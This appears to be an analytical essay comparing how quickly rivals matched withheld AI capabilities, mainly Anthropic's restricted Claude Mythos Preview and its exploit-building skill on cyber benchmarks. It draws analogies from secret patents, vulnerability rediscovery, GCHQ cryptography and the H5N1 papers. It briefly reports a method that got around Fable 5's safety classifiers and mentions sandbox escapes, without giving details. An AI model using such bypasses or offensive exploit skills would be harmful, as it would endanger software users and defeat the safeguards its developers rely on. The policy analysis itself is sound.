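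Compute could explain the lag at least as well as withheld research does. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed fairly steady because the gap in their compute has too. If so, publishing more research would not have brought the two much closer.

The lag also depends on which companies publish their weights. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by months even if no American laboratory became more secretive. Companies do change their minds. Baidu began releasing weights in 2025, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed and Meta has retreated from its earlier commitment to openness.

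Nearly all the closed models in these comparisons were on sale, so competitors could study their behaviour, test their own models against them and train on their answers. A developer that lets only a few trusted organisations use a model denies competitors most of these opportunities, so that model may stay ahead for longer than the usual few months.

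## Who caught up after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

In the same month that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, OpenAI released a model with similar results on many security tests. Developers of open-weight models took longer. By August, one open-weight model had matched Anthropic's best public model at reproducing known software flaws, but it was still months behind the leading closed models in overall security skills.

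### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing it as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model only to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

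Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell models of this strength once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers to have similar models before long. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) backed the restriction on the day of the announcement.

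Anthropic loosened its restrictions on 2 June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The paper also predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic was still cautious about general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

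One week later Anthropic decided its safeguards were good enough, and on 9 June it released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered requests that concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looked like attempts at distillation. Glasswing members could use Claude Mythos 5, the same new model without the cybersecurity safeguards. From then on, Anthropic was withholding particular abilities of a model that the public could otherwise use.

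This arrangement lasts only as long as nobody finds a reliable way around the classifiers. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a method that works on any request and found none, although the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress in a short test.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could only comply by switching both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. The government relaxed the controls about two and a half weeks later,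 and Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic still screens who can use the unrestricted models. In October it opened a three-level access programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into it. It has also kept improving the restricted model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the latest version in November.

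### How soon did OpenAI catch up?

OpenAI was the first to catch up, at most 23 days after Anthropic's announcement if we judge by the first tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April 2026. Nobody can train such a model in three weeks, so OpenAI must have almost finished GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse.

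AISI tested both models on narrow tasks and on larger tests called cyber ranges. Each narrow task requires one or a few specific skills, such as finding a weakness in a program and using it to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must take over step by step. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the narrow tasks AISI rated expert level. Before April 2025, no model could solve any tasks at that level.

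The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or security software. AISI also gave the model initial access to the network and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step test in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It nearly matched Mythos Preview on the six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

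But the models were further apart than these results suggest. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network test, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons had used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview very close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one.

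Six successes against three could easily be luck when each model has only ten attempts. Better evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful working attack, or exploit, that it can. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, a gap far larger than the margin of error. On shorter security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, so Anthropic's advantage was specifically in building exploits.

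Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of where the trend since early 2025 would put it (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The two models came out in the same month, so OpenAI was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic, though the intervals overlap.

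OpenAI had closed this gap by mid-August at the latest, when Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published a comparison in which OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 on ExploitBench and Fable 5 scored 78.0. On ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 293 flaws within six hours and Fable 5 for 247. Z.ai's table lists Fable 5 with its fallback to Opus 4.8, but Opus scored only 40.0 on ExploitBench, so Fable 5 must have been answering most of the requests.

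The second-developer clock therefore ran for about three weeks on narrow tasks and for up to four months on building exploits.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Sceptics pointed out that the public had been using GPT-5.5 for weeks without a wave of disastrous attacks, even though it seemed as capable as Mythos Preview. If it was that capable, Anthropic had either exaggerated the danger or withheld something people could already get elsewhere. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that how the two models compared depended on whether people meant finding flaws or exploiting them.

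Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. It could often turn a flaw into an attack that let an intruder run any program on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Glasswing members reported a far larger number of serious flaws than usual, but they had received up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. AISLE, a security startup, said that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already picked out the relevant code, so AISLE's result does not show that a small model would have found those flaws alone.

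The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave Mythos Preview a harder test. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and several AI tools had reportedly already examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The result may only mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

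Other organisations were more impressed. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and the curl maintainers noted that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms save defenders a lot of work, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

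Anthropic had therefore withheld a rare ability to build exploits and an already fairly common ability to find flaws. The sceptics were right that earlier models could do much of the searching for flaws, but GPT-5.5 was not equal to the model Anthropic's partners were using, as they had assumed. GPT-5.5's quiet launch is also weak evidence that such models are harmless, because OpenAI had added safeguards to the public version.

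### When could anyone download an equal?

AISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at the time. On 70 narrow tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the 32-step network test, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

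DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. It was five months behind on narrow tasks, but on the 32-step test it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the leading models. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on long attacks.

CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's security skills as similar to Opus 4.6's, so two government institutes agreed on its level. GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview, with 21.4% to 57.2% on ExploitBench and 39.3% to 65.6% on the shorter puzzles.

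If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind closed models, one would have equalled Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI cautioned against this kind of forecast. Its estimate of the lag was based on how quickly open-weight models had caught up with closed models released by February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since brought an unusually sharp improvement.

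The next candidate was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish as downloadable weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step test in 1 of 10 attempts. So a model that Moonshot planned to make downloadable could complete the whole simulated attack, at least occasionally, about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

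Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Those models gained full control of the target for about 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 did so for none. The two institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of test.

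Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights later that month. Its headline result came from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws. The model reads a description of each flaw and must produce an input that makes the faulty program crash. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The lead was about 11 flaws in a single run, too small to mean much. Epoch AI had warned in June that CyberGym was nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the highest score possible given its imperfect questions.

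GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below Fable 5's 78.0. It produced working exploits for 130 flaws on ExploitGym within six hours, about half as many as Fable 5.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete runs, of 10 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February | 16 | 0 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April | 22 (early version) | 3 (early version), 6 (newer version) | 57.2 |
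| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | – | 3 | 40.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 11 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | – | – | 54.4 |

*The score for GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's own. The ExploitBench scores come from slightly different set-ups, and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 in a later test.*

Little more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 may have come close to it at building exploits, scoring 54.4 against 57.2. CAISI measured Mythos Preview's score, while Z.ai measured its own model's, so the true gap could be wider. Z.ai's table shows a larger gap because it compares GLM-5.3 with Fable 5, a stronger model that Anthropic had released in the meantime.

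An independent estimate from Epoch AI was less favourable to GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's own scores. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. The index covers many more security tests than the three for which Z.ai published scores.

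GLM-5.3 is still useful to an attacker. Later in October, Epoch AI showed that the model could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

All of these models still need data-centre hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs about ten 80-gigabyte data-centre processors just to hold them. Price is a small obstacle for people who rent the processors instead of buying them. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

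### Why short tests and long attacks gave different answers

By August 2026, an open-weight model had matched Mythos's score on CyberGym, but none had matched it on attacks that require many steps.

Part of the explanation is that CyberGym is too easy to separate the best models. Four models in Z.ai's table, from four companies, scored between 83.3% and 84.5%, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym also covers only a small part of an attack. The model gets a description of the flaw, so it doesn't have to find it, and it only has to make the program crash. An intruder would have to do much more after the crash to take control of the machine.

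Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of 32 steps is equally difficult, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps and one that succeeds at 95% would look almost the same on short tasks. Their chances of completing the whole attack would be

0.98^32 ≈ 52% and 0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

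Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 of AISI's test and then got stuck, which looks more like the effect of one hard step than of many small errors. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular security skill or because they could not carry out a long plan. It also considered its network tests weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it had fewer network tests.

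The lag limits unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. A skilled attacker who wants help with one stage of an attack could already get most of it from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Someone with no skill needs a model that can reliably carry out the whole attack, and by these measurements the best open-weight models could not yet do that in the summer of 2026.

### Z.ai delays its own weights

Z.ai also briefly withheld GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments.

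The arrangement resembled Project Glasswing but was far shorter, and it was also a reaction to abilities that had grown quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributed all the improvement to further training. It wrote that the model's security skills had developed faster than it expected, though Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on security exercises.

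The partners had two weeks to look for flaws before everyone else had the model. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked for it. Any safeguards it added to the weights would be less lasting, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. Even without modification, its previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it.

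Z.ai presented the eventual release as a benefit to defenders, who in its view need open tools because attackers can already study open software. It could cite the recent experience of Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in involving OpenAI's models. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate after safeguards on leading American models, meant to stop attackers, blocked its requests.

Some people dispute that this justifies publishing such weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a wider disagreement between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot change its defences that fast.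 Papadatos also thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

The US government had no settled policy on open-weight models. The Next Web notes that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the security risks of leading models covered some closed models but reportedly no open-weight ones. When Z.ai announced its delay, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models as well, according to Axios.

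## How much of the delay comes from secrecy itself?

OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on short security tasks in about three weeks, while the public waited about two years for a downloadable model like GPT-3. Neither figure measures how much time secrecy added. Measuring that directly would require two similar groups of rivals, one with access to the withheld work and one without, and no AI case has such a control group. Developers also tend to withhold their most expensive and valuable systems, which rivals would be slow to match under any policy. Better comparisons come from patents, software flaws and mathematics.

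### Other explanations for a lag

At least four other things affect how long rivals take, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is too expensive | groups with the same information finish sooner if they have more hardware | ELF OpenGo took 5 months and Leela Chess Zero about 17, working from the same paper |
| Skilled staff are scarce | teams with enough hardware still fail | Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was far worse than the original |
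| Few people want a copy | rivals start late even after full publication | close copies of AlphaFold 2 came about a year after its code |
| Rivals are already at work | their projects began before the announcement | Google DeepMind announced its olympiad result two days after OpenAI |

The first three factors lengthen the lag and can make secrecy look more effective than it was. The fourth shortens it, because a rival that has nearly finished its own work has little to learn from a publication.

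If secrecy is the main obstacle, rivals should speed up once it ends. AlphaFold 3 allows a rough test, because DeepMind released the code six months after the paper. ByteDance took another 15 months to release a model that was better overall. Holding back the code for six months can't have delayed ByteDance by more than that, so most of its 21-month lag must have had other causes. The licence complicates this a little, because it ruled out commercial use and may have limited how a company's engineers could use the code.

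Secrecy is hardest to separate from a shortage of staff, because an engineer who changes jobs brings both skill and secrets to the new employer. Dated internal records would help a great deal, since they could show when a rival started its project, when its chips arrived and what its engineers spent their time on, but companies rarely publish them. Cottier had to rely on papers, interviews and his own judgment when he ranked compute first and missing information last for GPT-3.

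The delays from these causes can also overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Suppose a rival needs four months to work out a secret method and ten months to obtain chips, and does both at once. It can start training after ten months whether or not anyone publishes the method, so secrecy adds no delay. If the chips arrive after one month, secrecy delays training by three months. EleutherAI faced roughly the first situation in 2021, when its code was ready before its processors were.

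### Patents that the US government kept secret

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, covering inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An order halted the office's examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

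The economist Daniel Gross treated this as a natural experiment, an event that creates comparison groups without a researcher arranging them. A patent application filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) takes its headline figure from a draft of Gross's study, which compared secret patents filed in those two years. Citations roughly indicate how much later inventors built on a patent. On its own, this comparison could also reflect differences between the inventions of 1940 and 1945.

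Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, concluded that the secrecy orders kept the technology out of the public domain but appeared to reduce and delay later inventions based on it. According to Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the companies that had been doing the research also moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended.

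The study is good evidence that secrecy can slow other people's work, but it probably overstates what an AI developer can achieve alone. The government could also silence a second inventor who independently reached the same result and applied for a patent, whereas Anthropic can restrict its own model but not OpenAI's. We also can't convert 15% more citations into months of delay.

### A law that made inventors publish sooner

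In 2000, the United States did roughly the opposite of withholding research when it began publishing patent applications sooner. Until then, the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 changed the default to 18 months after filing, which made inventions public about a year and a half earlier on average.

In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) compared US patents covered by the new law with "twin" European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not cover. Because each pair shares an invention, the invention's quality and the popularity of its field are unlikely to explain any rise in citations to the US patent relative to its European twin after the law changed.

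After the change, other inventors cited US patents more often and sooner. Patents on distant but related subjects overlapped more, very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues took this as a sign that less research was being duplicated, presumably because companies learned sooner that someone else had already solved a problem. Publication also seems to have encouraged investment. In a working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues reported that research spending rose by 4% at firms exposed to patent-grant delays one standard deviation longer, where earlier publication should matter most.

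A study of the same law's effect on licensing gives a figure in months. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, looked at when biomedical companies licensed inventions to one another. After the law took effect, they signed these deals about ten months sooner on average. If biomedical applications also became public about 18 months earlier, then

10 / 18 ≈ 0.56,

so each month of secrecy had delayed a deal by a little over half a month. Interested companies could evidently learn about many inventions in other ways, or would have taken time to negotiate anyway.

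These effects probably run in the same direction for AI. DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 led several teams to rebuild the same model, the kind of duplication that earlier patent publication seems to have reduced. The ten months may not apply to AI, because a company that licenses a drug has a willing seller who can explain the invention. A company that wants to match a withheld AI model has no such help and must usually pay to train its own.

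The law also covered most inventors whether or not they wanted to publish. A third study of the law, Baruffaldi and Simeth's *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, could therefore use the date it took effect, 29 November 2000, as a sharp cutoff. No comparable rule has made AI developers publish their methods from a set date, so researchers can't compare models announced just before such a date with models announced just after.

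### How often do two people find the same software flaw?

Finding a software flaw doesn't require training a model, so compute and cost explain less of the delay before someone else finds the same flaw. We can therefore use studies of rediscovery to learn how long a secret lasts when rivals mainly need to look in the right place.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 software flaws and the exploits built from them. Most were zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't know about. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of such a collection within a year.

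In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of software projects and found higher rates of independent rediscovery. A second person had independently found 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% of those in the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% of those in the Android phone system between 2016 and 2017.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws in each study. Ablon and Bogart's collection came from people who build attacks and have reason to prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to notice. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in popular software, where many researchers search the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. Flaws that are easy to find will turn up more often in Herr's sample.

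Ablon and Bogart and Herr and colleagues also detected rediscovery differently, but both teams would have missed anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart could count a match only when a flaw from the private collection became public. In a conference presentation, Ablon acknowledged that they had compared private data with public data and that comparing several private collections would be better. Both estimates are therefore likely to be too low for a government or company that wants to know whether an enemy has the same secret.

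The rates matter most to someone who keeps many flaws secret. Out of 1,000 such flaws, other people would find and disclose about 60 in a year at RAND's rate, and would eventually find about 127 at the overall rate from the bug reports.

Rediscovery also tends to happen early. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of it took place within a month of the original flaw's disclosure. Commey's simple model doesn't fit this pattern well, because it assumes that the chance of matching a capability stays the same every month. Rediscoveries may cluster early because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw at about the same time. The true chance of rediscovery may also fall more slowly than it appears to in the records, because nobody can report a flaw again after the developer fixes it.

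Both studies are from 2017, when people did most of the searching for flaws. AI models like Mythos Preview can search much more code, and security teams using the same model may well find the same flaws. The current rate of rediscovery could therefore be much higher, though we can't tell from either study by how much.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly discovered public-key cryptography. Older forms of encryption require two people to share a secret key before they can communicate safely. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

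James Ellis showed in an internal GCHQ paper in January 1970 that people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear.

American researchers then made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption and a method of key agreement in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in April 1977.

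| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical encryption method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | 2–3 years |

Secrecy probably caused nearly all of this delay for the outside world. Cocks's method was more like finished model weights than a training method, in that mathematicians could have understood it as soon as they read it. With full publication, the lag would have been close to zero.

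Secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ itself. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while outsiders took about five months to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. Cocks reportedly solved the problem very soon after hearing about it, so part of GCHQ's difficulty may have been that too few people knew about the problem. This is a single case, and the outsiders may have been lucky.

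A mathematical secret might not last as long today. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and GCHQ said nothing that might have encouraged others to look. Far more people now study cryptography, and AI models can help them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in 2026

AI developers faced a similar choice in 2026. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time.

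In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses that affect cryptography in use, but gave no details. On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies (NSA and CISA) said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported such discoveries. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted government and industry to upgrade their systems quickly.

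In their statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The US government's new post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The two companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

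The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, reportedly wanted the companies to go further and pause their AI cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly paused its work since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to the Reuters story, the NSA was considering a right to see important findings first and a rule requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work.

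Pausing research differs from withholding a result because it also stops the company from learning anything new. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. The 90 days refer to general ability, not cryptography, so the pause didn't necessarily use up two-thirds of the lead. A pause in cryptography research also reduces a lead only if rivals are working on similar problems.

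Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, objected to slowing the research at all. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure of discoveries that could threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argued that people trust modern cryptography largely because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, even though both had reportedly paused their own work.

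The GCHQ case supports part of this objection, since outsiders did find everything the agency had hidden. But that took them years, so a temporary secret may still last long enough to be useful. Gross's study gives more support to Goldwasser's worry about harm to research. If secrecy orders drove companies out of whole fields for 15 years, a long pause could push AI companies away from the work that finds weaknesses before attackers do.

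The official warnings may also have helped rivals by hinting at where to look. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from outside experts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the secret discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography, with ordinary computers. If he was right, other researchers now have a much narrower problem to work on. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 may have helped its rivals in the same way, by showing them what was worth building.

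It is too early to measure a lag for these findings. The companies have not said when they found the weaknesses or what they are, so outsiders could not be sure that a new attack used one of them. VandeHei reports that private talks between the companies and the government began in the summer, which suggests that some of the relevant work was months old by December. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, the companies were not the first to find them.

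It is also unclear how much publication would have helped an attacker. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken any encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. If an attack needs more compute than most groups have, those groups could not carry it out even with full instructions, and secrecy would delay only the few that could. Outsiders may not be able to check for many years. GCHQ did not reveal its researchers' discoveries until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks found his method.

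## What did holding back the H5N1 bird flu papers achieve?

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers, but both papers came out in full five to seven months later.

Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, the Netherlands. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had helped pay for both projects.

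### Why the results caused alarm

H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. The true death rate may have been lower, since doctors can miss mild cases. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever spread between people. Flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects, so a strain that spreads between ferrets might also spread between people.

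The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Its members explained their concerns in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that before these experiments, nobody had been sure H5N1 could ever adapt to spread between mammals. They feared that someone could use the details to make a virus deadlier than the 1918 flu.

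Other people worried more that the altered viruses might escape from a laboratory by accident. Withholding the papers could not reduce that risk, because the viruses already existed.

### From a conference talk to full publication

The possibility of misuse didn't attract much attention until Fouchier presented his results at a conference in September 2011. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes an earlier expert panel that had closely examined the laboratory safety of such work. One of its members, Robert Webster, recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". Paul Keim of the NSABB thought they should have. The experiments had changed which animals the virus could infect and made it spread more easily, and an earlier report had warned biologists about both kinds of change.

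The NSABB reviewed the two manuscripts that autumn and unanimously advised the teams to publish their general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The teams received this advice on 1 December, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, and NIH made it public on 20 December. The board could not enforce it. Fouchier's team disagreed but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper for the journal *Science*. *Nature*, which was considering Kawaoka's paper, was still consulting the board.

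On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in some of their research to allow time for international discussion. They stopped trying to make dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and stopped experimenting with the H5N1 viruses that already did.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They included the researchers themselves and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They preferred full publication but wanted a public explanation of the research and a review of laboratory safety first.

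The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

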